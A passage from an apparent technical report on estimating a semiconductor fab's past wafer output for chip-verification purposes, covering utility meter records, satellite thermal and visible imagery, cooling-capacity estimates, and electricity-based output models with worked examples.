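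The planned water figures are even easier to misread, because they include water that Intel would recycle itself. The three fabs would use 14 million gallons (53,000 cubic metres) a day, but only about 8 million would come from the city as drinking water or treated wastewater. High Country News reported a planned 4.75 million gallons a day for TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, where in-house recycling should meet 65% of demand. If the 4.75 million includes recycled water, the fab will take in only about 1.7 million gallons a day.

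Plans also change before a fab opens. Micron first expected its planned complex in Clay, New York, to need about 20 million gallons of water a day. By August 2023, Micron had raised its estimate to 48 million, according to WRVO's *Micron estimates needing up to 48 million gallons of water a day* (2023). The first fab's opening has since moved from 2028 to 2030, according to Construction Dive.

Pollution permits have a similar limitation. Ocotillo's air permit will allow the campus to emit about 1.4 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year once either new fab is running. Intel reported 242,400 tonnes of direct emissions there in 2025, about 17% of that limit. The two figures may count emissions slightly differently, but the limit is clearly well above actual emissions.

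Some planning documents include figures for past consumption. According to the Ocotillo assessment, the campus used 15.8 million therms of natural gas in 2023, equal to about 460 GWh, and electricity made up about 80% of its energy use in 2022. If the share was the same in 2023 and nearly all the rest was gas, the campus used about 1.9 TWh of electricity that year. Because the 80% figure is approximate, the estimate could be off substantially. A share of 78% would give 1.6 TWh, and 82% would give 2.1 TWh.

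A planning document for one fab can also help estimate utility use at a fab in another country. TSMC is copying its Fab 18 in Tainan as closely as it can in Arizona, according to the CHIPS Program Office's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC AZ* (2024). The Arizona plant's utility needs, once adjusted for the desert climate and differences in recycling, may therefore give a rough idea of Fab 18's.

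### Records of Chinese fabs

An estimate of Chinese AI chip production would need separate figures for the few SMIC fabs that make the company's most advanced chips. Company-wide averages are not enough, because output at those fabs could grow while older fabs slowed down.

Foreign owners sometimes publish figures for individual Chinese sites. Intel, for example, lists water use for its Chengdu plant, but that plant packages and tests chips rather than making wafers. Intel's reports stopped covering its only wafer fab in China, in Dalian, when it sold the fab.

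China also requires environmental assessments for new factories. The published versions often state the planned capacity and expected electricity and water use, so they are a useful starting point for a fab whose owner reports nothing else. However, these figures are projections, and the government can withhold a sensitive project's assessment from the public.

Inspectors would need a list of fabs before requesting any records. Commercial databases are incomplete, particularly for China, where companies have little incentive to disclose what their fabs can do. OECD's *The chip landscape* notes that the databases added some investments in Chinese fabs only after the media had reported them. It concludes that China's actual wafer capacity is probably higher than the paper's estimate. Utility records for every fab in a database could therefore still miss some production.

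### Shared meters and on-site generation

Many fabs share a site with other users of electricity and water. At Ocotillo, four fabs were operating in 2024 alongside offices, a wafer-testing building and two central plants with chillers, boilers and wastewater treatment. The buildings share some of these systems, so even a perfect record for the campus would not show how much each fab used.

The total is hard to divide between fabs. Fab 42 accounts for 36% of the planned water use of the three newest fabs but 20% of their electricity. Dividing their combined electricity use in proportion to water use would give Fab 42 about 3.0 GWh a day, almost 80% too much.

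A packaging line or data centre behind the same meter would add to the problem. A data centre with a steady load would look like part of the fab's base load. If it opened while the fab was cutting production, the site's total electricity use might not change.

Official records sometimes cover more than one site. Intel's *Title V Operating Permit Application Modification* (2024) concerns a single air permit for two Oregon campuses, Aloha and Ronler Acres. But Intel's water table lists them separately, and Ronler Acres uses about ten times as much water as Aloha.

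Some of a fab's electricity may be on a supplier's bill. Two suppliers are building plants on TSMC's Arizona site to provide the fabs with gases such as nitrogen. If those plants have their own meters, TSMC's bill will leave out electricity that would be on the bill of a chipmaker that produces its own nitrogen. An analyst comparing the two companies' fabs would have to add the suppliers' electricity to TSMC's or leave gas production out of both.

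If a fab generates electricity on site, the grid meter understates its use, which is the opposite of the problem with a shared meter. At Ocotillo, the solar panels over the car park make little difference, because they can produce only 7.7 MW, about 2% of the average load of the three newest fabs at full production. A gas-fired power plant could supply far more, but its fuel use would show up in gas purchase records. Generating all the electricity for those three fabs at 50% efficiency would take about 6,200 GWh of gas a year, 13 times what the whole campus used in 2023. Inspectors should therefore ask for records of gas and diesel purchases as well as electricity bills.

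### Who controls the records

A record's independence depends on who is under inspection. If a government is checking one of its own companies, a state-owned utility's records may be good evidence, since the company has no control over the utility. Under an international agreement, the state itself is under inspection. It could order its utility to alter the records, and it probably has influence over the fab as well. This matters most in China, where state-owned companies run the grid.

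A private utility has less reason to help a government hide chips, though the government could still pressure it. It also has commercial ties to the fab, which may be one of its largest customers. Even public bodies can have such ties. Chandler's city government runs a plant at Ocotillo that cleans some of Intel's used water for reuse. Intel donated the land, paid for much of the construction and covers the running costs. Inspectors shouldn't treat the city's figures as fully independent of Intel's, although these ties don't make the figures wrong.

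Companies write their own sustainability reports and usually pay another firm to check them. Apex, which checked Intel's 2025 figures, tested a sample of the data and treated errors as material if they exceeded 5% in either direction. For Intel's energy use, 5% is about 600 GWh, nearly as much electricity as Fab 42 would use in a year at full production. The check was designed to catch large mistakes in company totals, so it offers little protection against a deliberate error at one fab.

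Published figures are also harder to alter without leaving a trace than unpublished utility data. If a company published its water use in 2022, copies of the report now exist in many places, and anyone with an old copy can ask why a figure has changed.

### Access and retention

Public sources would rarely be enough for a useful estimate of one fab's output. An agreement would have to give inspectors the utility's original readings, preferably straight from the utility, and diagrams showing what each meter supplies and the dates of any changes. Inspectors would need the same information for gas, reclaimed water and trucked water. If several companies share a connection, the agreement would also have to cover the other companies' records.

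Fab owners would probably object to sharing detailed load data, because it could show competitors how busy a fab was. Inspectors could examine the data at the fab or the utility and take away only the totals they needed.

Chip companies already let some outsiders into their fabs. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *Intel Chandler 2023 Certification Report* (2023) describes a four-day audit at Ocotillo in March 2023. Assessors visited the ultrapure water plant, the industrial waste systems and the supporting equipment beneath the clean room. They were checking Intel's water management rather than its wafer output, but inspectors tracing pipes and meters would need to visit much the same places.

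Inspectors could also test the meters during such a visit. If the submeters and the utility's meter agree over several months, and the wiring hasn't changed, the older readings are more believable.

Some past meter readings may no longer exist. Accounting rules usually make companies keep their bills for several years, so monthly totals should survive at both the utility and the fab. No common international rule sets how long short-interval readings must be kept, and a utility may delete them, or keep only averages, once it no longer needs them for billing. Inspectors who arrive five years after a fab made its first AI chips might find monthly totals for the whole period but short-interval readings for only the last two or three years.

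As soon as negotiations begin, governments could order utilities and fab owners to stop deleting records. If they waited until the agreement took effect, more records would be lost, and a government that wanted to hide its production would have time to let the most useful ones expire.

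## What satellites can show about a fab's activity

Satellites were photographing the sites of most modern fabs before construction began, and the owners can't alter those images. An analyst can look for buildings and outdoor equipment in visible light, warm surfaces in thermal infrared, and vapour rising from cooling towers. These signs can show when a company built or extended a fab, and often whether it was running, but they are much less useful for estimating how many wafers it made.

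### Resolution and archives

The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 cm across, small enough for an analyst to count the fans on a cooling unit. Commercial images with pixels of 1 m or smaller go back to 1999, but their coverage has gaps. Landsat, a series of American government satellites, has photographed the ground more regularly since 1972, with 80 m pixels at first and 30 m pixels since 1982. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10 m pixels and show land clearing and new buildings.

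Thermal images are coarser than visible-light images. Thermal infrared waves are about 20 times as long, so a camera needs an aperture 20 times as wide to see the same detail from the same height (Zhang, 2000, *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*). The Landsat figures below come from *Landsat satellite missions*, a guide by the German computing centre LRZ. HotSat is a series of satellites from the British company SatVu.

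| Satellite | Size of a thermal pixel | Period covered |
|---|---:|---|
| Landsat 4 and 5 | 120 m | 1982–2012 |
| Landsat 7 | 60 m | 1999–2022 |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 2013 onward |
| HotSat-1 | 3.5 m | June–December 2023 |
| HotSat-2 and 3 | Similar to HotSat-1 | 2026 onward |

Landsat 8 and 9 each pass over a site every 16 days, eight days apart, according to the US Geological Survey. Clouds spoil many of the images. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, found about five usable daytime images a year of a site in Ohio, out of about 22 possible.

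A fab measuring 400 m by 200 m would cover about eight Landsat 8 thermal pixels, and some of those would include roads or other buildings. Bernstein used ten pixels as a rough minimum for telling whether a plant was running. USGS distributes the thermal data on a 30 m grid, but the finer grid adds no detail. One pixel could also easily mix heat from two buildings in the core of Hsinchu Science Park, where Tom's Hardware's *China posts photo of Taiwan's chip hub in political message* lists seven TSMC fabs and a packaging plant.

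HotSat would put about 6,500 pixels on the same roof, but its archive is short. HotSat-1 operated only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*. SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 was producing images by April 2026 and that SatVu had released HotSat-3's first images by December. The company plans ten satellites that could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. That would help monitor future production, but for most past years an analyst would have to rely on Landsat and a few research instruments with similarly large pixels.

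### Warm roofs and vapour at nuclear sites

The best-known precedent comes from proposals for a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. In *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) asked whether satellites could confirm that a country had shut its plants. They used declassified photographs from Corona, an American spy satellite programme, to illustrate what the new 1 m commercial images would reveal. The photographs showed vapour above the large cooling towers of working plutonium reactors. Zhang and von Hippel also found that Landsat 5, despite its 120 m thermal pixels, could detect the warm roofs of large operating gaseous diffusion plants.

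One of these was the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, which used about 2,260 MW at full capacity, roughly 6 kW per square metre of its process buildings. Zhang shows a Landsat thermal image from March 1994 in which all three buildings stand out clearly. Another Landsat image, from February 1991, shows vapour from the cooling towers even though its pixels are 30 m across.

The study showed that satellites could help distinguish an operating plant from a closed one, but it gave no way to work out how much uranium a plant had enriched. Zhang thought images would be less useful at plants that a country openly kept running, because it could be hard to tell whether they were producing material for weapons or for other uses. He also concluded that the thermal satellites of the time could not detect a centrifuge plant. Detecting one would take pixels of about 20 m and a sensor that could distinguish temperatures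 0.1°C apart.

Bernstein then tried to measure a change in activity from the same two images of Portsmouth. By 1994 the operators had shut down 85–90% of the enrichment stages in one building. Its roof was about 11°C warmer than the surrounding area in the 1991 image, when the building was in full use, but almost 18°C warmer than the surrounding area in the 1994 image. An analyst using heat to measure activity would have concluded that activity in the building had increased.

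Weather probably explains most of this. The 1991 image dates from a colder, windier day, and Bernstein calculated that a 15 mph wind could cool the roofs by about 15°C, while sunshine could warm them by 10–15°C. Comparing buildings within one image removes some of these effects. In 1994 the roof of the mostly idle building was 4°C cooler than the roof of the building where activity had changed little. In 1991 it had been less than 1°C cooler. But the supplier's image processing could account for 2°C of the 1994 difference, and small differences in how well the roofs radiated heat could account for another 2–3°C, so Bernstein could not be sure that he had detected the shutdown.

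### How a fab gives off heat

A large fab may not have as warm a roof as a small diffusion plant, even when it uses more power. The air beneath a diffusion plant's roof is at 60°C or more, whereas a fab keeps its clean room at about 22°C. Zhang expected Landsat 7 to detect the warm roof of China's diffusion plant at Lanzhou, which he estimated drew 86 MW at its maximum capacity. The fab in Applied Materials' example uses 1 TWh a year, an average of 114 MW.

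Bernstein's equation for the temperature of a roof, ignoring sun and wind, shows how much this matters:

(K ÷ x)(T_in − T_roof) = C(T_roof − T_air) + εσ(T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴)

The left side is the heat that reaches each square metre of roof from inside, and the right side is the heat it loses to the air and by radiation. K is the roof's conductivity (0.5 W per metre per °C), x is its thickness (0.1 m), and C is the rate of heat loss to still air (10 W per square metre per °C). ε is the roof's emissivity (about 0.9), which measures how well it radiates, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Temperatures in the radiation term are in kelvin.

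With air at 60°C inside and 4°C outside, the roof is 14°C warmer than the outside air. With 22°C inside, it is less than 5°C warmer. The difference falls below 2°C on a 15°C day and disappears on a 22°C day. A well-insulated modern roof would show even smaller differences. An office heated to 22°C would look much the same. The fab keeps its clean room at 22°C whatever its output, so the roof would not get warmer when the fab made more wafers.

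Most of a fab's heat leaves through cooling equipment. Vapour above a cooling tower shows that the fab is getting rid of heat, but the size of the plume is a poor guide to how much, because plumes can stretch much further in humid air. A thermal image with 3.5 m pixels might show which towers were warm, and therefore probably in use.

An analyst would learn little more from even a perfect measurement of the fab's heat than from an electricity record. Because of the base load, a half-full fab would give off nearly as much heat as a full one. A fab that had closed and switched off its air handling should be easier to recognise, especially if several images taken in cold weather showed no vapour.

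No published study appears to have used thermal images to estimate the output of an operating fab.

### Tests of thermal monitoring

SatVu makes stronger claims for its images. Its *First light, real insight* (2026) describes the Gorgon gas liquefaction plant in Australia as running at 50% of capacity and the Jamnagar oil refinery in India as running below full capacity. The company gives no production figures from either site to check these claims against.

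SatVu's claim that it can detect whether a plant is on has better support. The company's satellite photographed a Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced that the refinery had restarted. In SatVu's *Hot or Not*, analysts at another firm, AllSource, matched hot spots to the exhaust stacks and heat exchangers of one unit at the Golden Pass gas liquefaction plant and concluded that the unit was running. Counting hot units could give a rough idea of how busy such a plant is. This would work less well at a fab, where hundreds of tools sit under one roof and share cooling. SatVu's *The Invisible Economy* (2025) lists metal production, refineries, data centres and energy plants, but not fabs, as examples of industries suited to thermal monitoring.

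Independent tests of thermal images have given mixed results. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from the American think tank CSIS, compared 29 sets of Landsat images of North Korea's main nuclear site, taken between January 2022 and March 2024, with other evidence of when two reactors were running. The heat signal was never strong when the reactors were known to be off, but it was weak in seven of the months when at least one was running. In February 2023 the images showed no signal from the older reactor, although another satellite had photographed cooling water flowing out of it three days earlier.

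A strong heat signal at Yongbyon was good evidence that a reactor was on, but a missing signal was little evidence that it was off. A fab gives off heat even when it isn't processing wafers, so a strong signal there would not show that it was making chips.

The broadest evidence comes from *Nowcasting Firms’ Operating Activities from Satellite Data on Thermal Infrared Radiation* (Xue, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), which tracked 28,236 factories belonging to listed Chinese companies. The factories gave off significantly less thermal radiation after disruptions to their operations, and the radiation predicted the companies' later sales growth, costs and employment. Heat therefore carries some information about industrial activity, but a pattern across thousands of factories can be strong even if the reading for any one of them is unreliable.

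### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Another approach is to count the cooling equipment instead of measuring the heat. Researchers at Epoch AI use this method to estimate how much power data centres can use. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, they collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's cooling capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. They then calculate:

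IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that computers and their networking equipment use. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and used their model to estimate a total capacity of 210.5 MW. The amount of water the towers could handle, according to a permit, converts to about 212 MW.

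Not every estimate is this close. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, they used those comparisons to adjust the model, so it may be less accurate at new sites.

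Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. The researchers first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which has both towers and chillers, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The published figure was 300 MW.

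The same approach would probably be less accurate for a fab. Almost all of a data centre's heat comes from the electricity it uses, but a fab must also cool and dry large volumes of outside air. Its cooling plant therefore removes some heat that comes from the weather, and needs enough capacity for the hottest, most humid days. A fab's owner is also likely to install spare cooling units, since a cooling failure could ruin wafers, and may build cooling for tools that won't arrive for years. All of this would make the fab's electricity use look higher than it is. Some of a fab's heat leaves with its exhaust air instead of through the cooling towers, which would have the opposite effect.

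Suppose an analyst counts cooling towers with a total capacity of 300 MW. If a quarter of that capacity is spare, and a fifth of the rest is for cooling outside air on the hottest days, the fab's own electricity use accounts for at most 180 MW. If the fab has only half its tools so far, it might average 100 MW, a third of the towers' capacity. Visible cooling capacity therefore works better as a rough upper limit on a fab's power use than as an estimate of it.

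Substations can provide another upper limit on a site's power use. At the Colossus data center, one substation looked about the same size as another that was planned to supply 150 MW, so an analyst could infer a similar capacity. The local utility's figures later matched that estimate. This method is harder to use in China, where substations are often inside buildings.

### Dating and identifying fabs

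The Federation of American Scientists concluded that visible-light images are better for tracking construction than what happens afterwards. Its study followed a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. A company's dates for a fab could be wrong in the same way.

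The shorter the gap between usable images, the more closely an analyst can date a change. Zhang describes a Corona photograph of China's Jiuquan reactor from October 1965 that shows four finished cooling towers and two under construction. A photograph from September 1967 shows all six complete. Those two images alone would date the completion of the last two towers only to within almost two years. The reactor reportedly started up at the end of 1966. With frequent Sentinel-2 images, an analyst could usually date changes to the outside of a modern fab to within weeks or months.

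The start of production is harder to date, because workers install the tools after the roof is on, where satellites can't see them. The building's completion gives the earliest plausible date. Vapour might narrow the range. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, concluded that a Chinese nuclear fuel reprocessing plant had probably started up, after images from January 2026 onward showed periodic bursts of steam beside it. At a fab, though, vapour could appear months before the first wafers, since the clean room has to be running before the tools arrive.

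In 2025 the Financial Times published Planet Labs satellite images of three new plants in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, construction began in 2022, and the newspaper identified one plant as Huawei's first fab of its own. It attributed the other two to SiCarrier, which makes chip-making tools, and the chip maker SwaySure.

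The images supported the dates, but the newspaper relied on people close to the companies and on site visits to work out who ran each plant. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, however, cited sources who thought the supposed Huawei plant probably belonged to SwaySure. It also reported that The Elec, a Korean outlet, had used satellite analysis to attribute three fabs to SwaySure. An estimate of national chip output depends less on who owns each plant than on what it makes, which is also difficult to see from above. For example, a toolmaker might use its plant to test its machines rather than to produce wafers for sale.

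### Checking utility records against images

Images are particularly useful for checking other records for mistakes or gaps. U-2 photographs of the Urals confirmed most of what Reeves had worked out about the electricity supply there. If a fab's electricity records begin in 2024 but images show vapour rising from its cooling towers in 2022, inspectors should ask for the missing years. If the records show far more electricity use than the visible cooling could support, the meter may also cover another site.

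An analyst could also use images to set a separate upper limit on electricity use for each stage of a fab's growth. Suppose images show 150 MW of cooling from the start of 2021 and 300 MW from the start of 2023. By the end of 2024 the fab could have used at most about 7.9 TWh, compared with 10.5 TWh if all the cooling had been there from the start of 2021. But if the true cooling capacity could be 1.4 times the estimate, the limit rises to about 11 TWh, which more than cancels the reduction gained by dating the expansion.

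A government could try to make future satellite images misleading. Bernstein lists ways to disguise a building's heat, including better insulation, a different roof surface, and piping the heat to another part of the site. None of these would change images that already exist. USGS, which keeps the Landsat archive, is part of the US government, so if American fabs were under inspection, other countries might prefer European images or copies of the Landsat data they had downloaded earlier.

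## Turning consumption into a range of wafer output

Much of a fab's electricity use is base load, which doesn't vary with wafer output, so output falls by a larger percentage than electricity use does. If a fab used 15% less electricity than it does when full, it could have made 30% or 75% fewer wafers, depending on the size of the base load. An analyst can't determine the base load from the electricity record alone, so the record gives only a range of possible outputs. That range becomes much narrower if the analyst also knows what the fab made in other years.

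### Solving for output

In the two-part model, a fab's electricity use E consists of a base load E₀ and m for each of the W wafers it processes. Solving for output gives:

W = (E − E₀) ÷ m

An illustrative fab uses 1,200 GWh to make 600,000 wafers in a full year. In a past year, with the same tools and products, it used 1,020 GWh. The table shows how many wafers it made that year for different base loads.

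| Base load as a share of full load | E₀ (GWh) | m (kWh per wafer) | Wafers made on 1,020 GWh |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 600 | 1,000 | 420,000 |
| 60% | 720 | 800 | 375,000 |
| 70% | 840 | 600 | 300,000 |
| 80% | 960 | 400 | 150,000 |
| 85% | 1,020 | 300 | 0 |

The estimate falls faster at higher base loads. Raising the base load from 50% to 60% lowers the estimate by 45,000 wafers, but raising it from 70% to 80% lowers it by 150,000. The record also rules out a base load above 85%, since the fab would then have used more than 1,020 GWh without making any wafers.

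Simple proportion gives 510,000 wafers (85% of 600,000), which is higher than every figure in the table because it assumes no base load. If the known output comes from the quieter year, simple proportion instead underestimates output in the busier one. Suppose the base load is 70% and the analyst knows only that the fab made 300,000 wafers on 1,020 GWh. For the 1,200 GWh year, simple proportion would give about 353,000 wafers instead of 600,000. An inspector looking for hidden production could therefore miss almost 250,000 wafers.

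### How errors widen the estimate

For small errors, the relative error in output is approximately:

ΔW/W ≈ [E ÷ (E − E₀)] × ΔE/E − [E₀ ÷ (E − E₀)] × ΔE₀/E₀ − Δm/m

With a 70% base load, the fab used only 180 of its 1,020 GWh for processing wafers. A 1% error in the meter reading therefore changes the wafer estimate by 5.7%, while a 1% error in the base load changes it by 4.7% and a 1% error in the marginal electricity changes it by 1%. The first two effects grow as output falls, so the method is least accurate for years of low output.

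A good billing meter should keep the error in E small. The base load is a larger source of error, because an analyst is unlikely to know it more precisely than to within 5%. If m is fixed at 600 kWh, an error of 5% either way in the base load gives a range of 230,000 to 370,000 wafers.

The full-output year reduces this error. The base load and the marginal electricity for 600,000 wafers must add up to 1,200 GWh, so an analyst who sets the base load too high must also set m too low. The two errors partly cancel, and the range narrows to 260,000–331,000 wafers.

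### What a year of known output adds

An analyst who didn't know the fab's output in any year would need data from other fabs. Pillai's curve relating output to electricity per unit explains 76% of the variation between fabs (in logarithms). Together with the spread he reports, this implies that a typical fab's electricity use is 20–25% above or below the curve. An estimate of output from electricity would then typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and for about one fab in twenty it would be wrong by a factor of more than two.

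Knowing the output of the full year removes most of the differences between fabs, but the base load could still be anywhere from 50% to 80%. A second year of known output can largely settle the base load. Suppose the illustrative fab made 450,000 wafers in another year and used 1,095 GWh. The extra 150,000 wafers in the full year took 105 GWh, so m is 700 kWh and the base load is 780 GWh. The fab must have made about 343,000 wafers in the 1,020 GWh year.

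Electricity use also changes for reasons unrelated to output. If such changes could have raised or lowered the 1,095 GWh figure by 10 GWh, the estimate ranges from 316,000 to 365,000, which is still much narrower than 150,000–420,000.

The second known year helps only if its output was very different from the first year's. If the fab had made 570,000 wafers that year, just 30,000 below full output, the two years' electricity use would differ by 21 GWh. The same uncertainty of 10 GWh would then give a range of about 109,000 to 426,000 wafers, which is no improvement.

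The best candidates for known years are those before anyone had a reason to hide chips, if the company's production and sales records from that time survive. Inspectors could also count wafers for several months after an agreement begins, but they would need to correct for any tools the owner had added since the year they want to estimate.

Short-interval readings can set a lower limit on output. A fab's base load can't be higher than its lowest total load, except during shutdowns, when workers may turn off tools that normally idle. If the quietest month ran at an annual rate of 900 GWh, after correcting for the season, the base load was at most 900 GWh. The fab must then have made at least 240,000 wafers in the year it used 1,020 GWh.

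### Testing a declared figure

Suppose the owner declares 480,000 wafers for a year in which the fab made 600,000, or 25% more. In Pillai's comparison of fabs, total electricity rises with output to the power 0.555, so 25% more output would mean about 13% more electricity (1.25 to the power 0.555 is 1.13). His weaker estimate, which also accounts for the fab's technology, gives 17%.

Because these percentages compare different fabs, they would suit an owner who made the extra wafers in an undeclared extension. An owner who just ran the existing tools harder would use much less extra electricity:

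| Base load as a share of full load | Expected for 480,000 wafers (GWh) | Actual use (GWh) | Excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1,080 | 1,200 | 11% |
| 70% | 1,128 | 1,200 | 6% |
| 80% | 1,152 | 1,200 | 4% |

Ordinary changes at a fab can easily be this large. TSMC reports new electricity savings of about 3% in one year. Chen and colleagues estimated that reducing excess exhaust air could save 4–9% of a fab's electricity costs, and that significant improvement was possible within weeks. If an owner made the extra 120,000 wafers and cut the exhaust flow in the same year, total electricity use might not rise.

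New tools have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of a 1 TWh fab, a full set of tools used 400 GWh at idle, so 10% more tools would add 4% to the fab's electricity use before they processed a wafer. Weather probably matters less over a full year. If chillers use a quarter of the electricity and a hot year raises their use by 5%, the total rises by just over 1%.

Suppose inspectors can explain the illustrative fab's annual electricity use only to within 5%, or 60 GWh. With a 70% base load, that gap could hide 100,000 wafers, enough for up to 6 million large accelerator dies. With an 80% base load, it could hide 150,000 wafers.

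TSMC's published figures allow a rough test of the 0.555 rule. The third column below shows each year's growth in output, estimated by applying the rule to the growth in electricity use. The last column shows the growth in mask layers implied by the company's reports.

| Year | Growth in electricity | Growth in output estimated from electricity | Growth in mask layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 12% | 23% | 15% |
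| 2022 | 17% | 32% | 10% |
| 2023 | 10% | 19% | −25% |
| 2024 | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| 2025 | 13% | 24% | 22% |

The rule works well in 2024 and 2025, but this is probably luck, since it gets the direction wrong in 2023. Over the five years it implies that output almost tripled, whereas the number of mask layers rose by 38%. Simple proportion does better but still gives a 79% increase. TSMC is a hard case because it was opening new fabs throughout the period, but a country rapidly building up its chip industry would be just as hard.

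### Why a long series helps

Comparing the same fab across years removes the effect of anything that stays constant. If the tools and products don't change, the difference in output between two years is the difference in electricity divided by m, because the base load cancels. Climate, building design and how the company reads its meters also matter much less than they do in a comparison between fabs.

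A long series also averages out random variation. Suppose inspectors can predict a fab's monthly electricity use to within about 3%. If the monthly errors are independent, the error in a 12-month average is about 0.9%, small enough to reveal the 6% excess in the declaration example. But the errors are not fully independent, because a new tool raises the load in every later month. Inspectors would need a dated list of equipment changes to correct for this.

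The most useful test would be to fit the model to the early years of a series and use it to predict the later ones. If an owner began to under-report in 2023, a model fitted to the years up to 2022 should leave some electricity use unexplained from then on.

This would not catch an owner who had always declared the same fraction of the true output. Suppose the true marginal electricity is 600 kWh per wafer and the owner always declares 80% of the wafers. The declared figures would fit the electricity record perfectly, but m would appear to be 750 kWh per wafer. To detect this, inspectors would need to measure m themselves by counting wafers while they read the meter.

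Adding water records improves an electricity-based estimate less than an independent source would, because idle capacity and new fabs distort both records. If two estimates each have an error of 30%, their average has an error of about 21% when the errors are independent, but about 28% when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. A high correlation seems realistic, since estimates from TSMC's electricity and water records were both far too high for 2023.

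Water is more useful for spotting gaps in the electricity record. If water intake rises while electricity use stays flat, the fab may have started generating some of its own power, although it may instead be reusing less water.

### Setting an upper limit

To get an upper limit on output, the analyst divides the fab's electricity use by the lowest credible electricity use per wafer. The per-wafer figure has to be below what the most efficient fab could achieve, so an industry average is too high. Even the lowest value in a survey may be too high, because fabs vary so widely.

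For a 5 nm process, a cautious minimum might be 1,100 kWh per wafer, which is the figure for TSMC's sixth year if imec's estimate applies to its first. With 1,020 GWh, the illustrative fab could then have made at most 927,000 wafers.

Its installed tools set a tighter limit of 600,000 wafers. Inspectors would calculate this kind of limit from the type of machine that limits the output of the whole line, often lithography. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the fab has ten EUV machines, each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, and each machine can make 1.2 million exposures a year. Together they can process 600,000 wafers a year. If two machines arrived halfway through the year, the limit for that year would be 540,000.

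At 1,100 kWh per wafer, electricity would set the tighter limit only if the fab used less than 660 GWh in the year. With a 70% base load, this fab would use 840 GWh even if it made nothing. A simple electricity limit is therefore most useful for a fab that had only some of its tools, was shut for part of the year, or has no reliable equipment list.

The fab's full-year consumption gives a much better limit. If the tools and products were the same, the fab made at most 510,000 wafers, the figure given by simple proportion. If inspectors measure the idle tools and the building systems and find that the base load is at least half of the full load, the limit falls to 420,000.

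Dividing a past year's electricity use by today's electricity per wafer usually gives a safe upper limit on wafer output, because fabs tend to become more efficient and probably needed more electricity per wafer in the past. But older products often had fewer mask layers and so needed less electricity per wafer, which makes it safer to calculate the limit in mask layers and then convert it to wafers.

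If the fab had its own generators, any limit based on electricity would have to include the most they could have produced.

### How the Federal Reserve used electricity data

Economists have long used electricity to estimate production. In the 1960s the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began a survey of industrial electricity use to help calculate its monthly index of industrial production. Bayard and Gilbert (2006), in *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization*, explain that electricity use tends to be highly correlated with production in industries that rely heavily on machinery, but they don't quantify the correlation. The Federal Reserve used electricity data mainly for highly automated industries that made too many different products to count.

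By the end, the index relied on electricity data for twenty industries, including printing, soap, metal foundries and office furniture. Together they made up 10.9% of the index in 2004. Chip making was not among them, and for semiconductors the Federal Reserve divides the value of output by a price index, according to its *Industrial Production Explanatory Notes*.

The survey ended in 2005 because too few companies were taking part. It was voluntary, and many power companies merged after the US deregulated its electricity markets. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2005), the number of respondents and the share of industrial electricity they covered had both fallen by about 30% since 1997, leaving 160 utilities and 150 companies that generated their own power. The data had become "unacceptably volatile". The Federal Reserve switched to using hours worked by production staff.

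None of these accounts suggests that electricity use had stopped following production, but the Federal Reserve had never relied on it for long without correcting it against other data. The Federal Reserve's *Electric Power Explanatory Notes* say that the survey covered about half of the electricity sold to manufacturers in 1997, and that the staff corrected the electricity series with census data. The staff also adjusted the production index itself to match annual output figures, so they needed electricity data only to estimate how production moved between those figures. An analyst studying a fab might have to use electricity data to estimate several years of output from one or two known years.

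The Federal Reserve warns that changes in technology or the business cycle can affect the factors it uses to convert inputs into output. Efficiency gains and the base load cause similar problems at a fab.

### Taiwan's electricity index

The Taiwan Research Institute publishes a monthly Electricity Prosperity Index, based on large customers' electricity use, along with an estimate of economic growth. In March 2024 the index rose by only 0.07% from a year earlier, but the institute estimated economic growth of 5.6% (Taipei Times, 2024). In July 2025 industrial high-voltage use rose by 0.34%, and the institute estimated growth of 3.5% (Taipei Times, 2025).

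In the second of those months, the electricity figure was higher but the growth estimate was lower, so the institute is presumably also using other information. The reports give no correlation between the index and economic growth, and no margin of error.

The totals also hide large differences between industries. In August 2025 industrial electricity use rose by 1.12%, while the semiconductor industry's use rose by 9.53% to a record (Taipei Times, 2025). Over 2025 as a whole, Taiwan's electricity demand fell slightly (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan says 2025 power supply stayed ample as demand eased*), while TSMC's worldwide use rose by 12.6% (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026, *TSMC's Power Demand Hits 10% of Taiwan's Supply*). An analyst with only the national total would have seen no sign of the growth in chip making.

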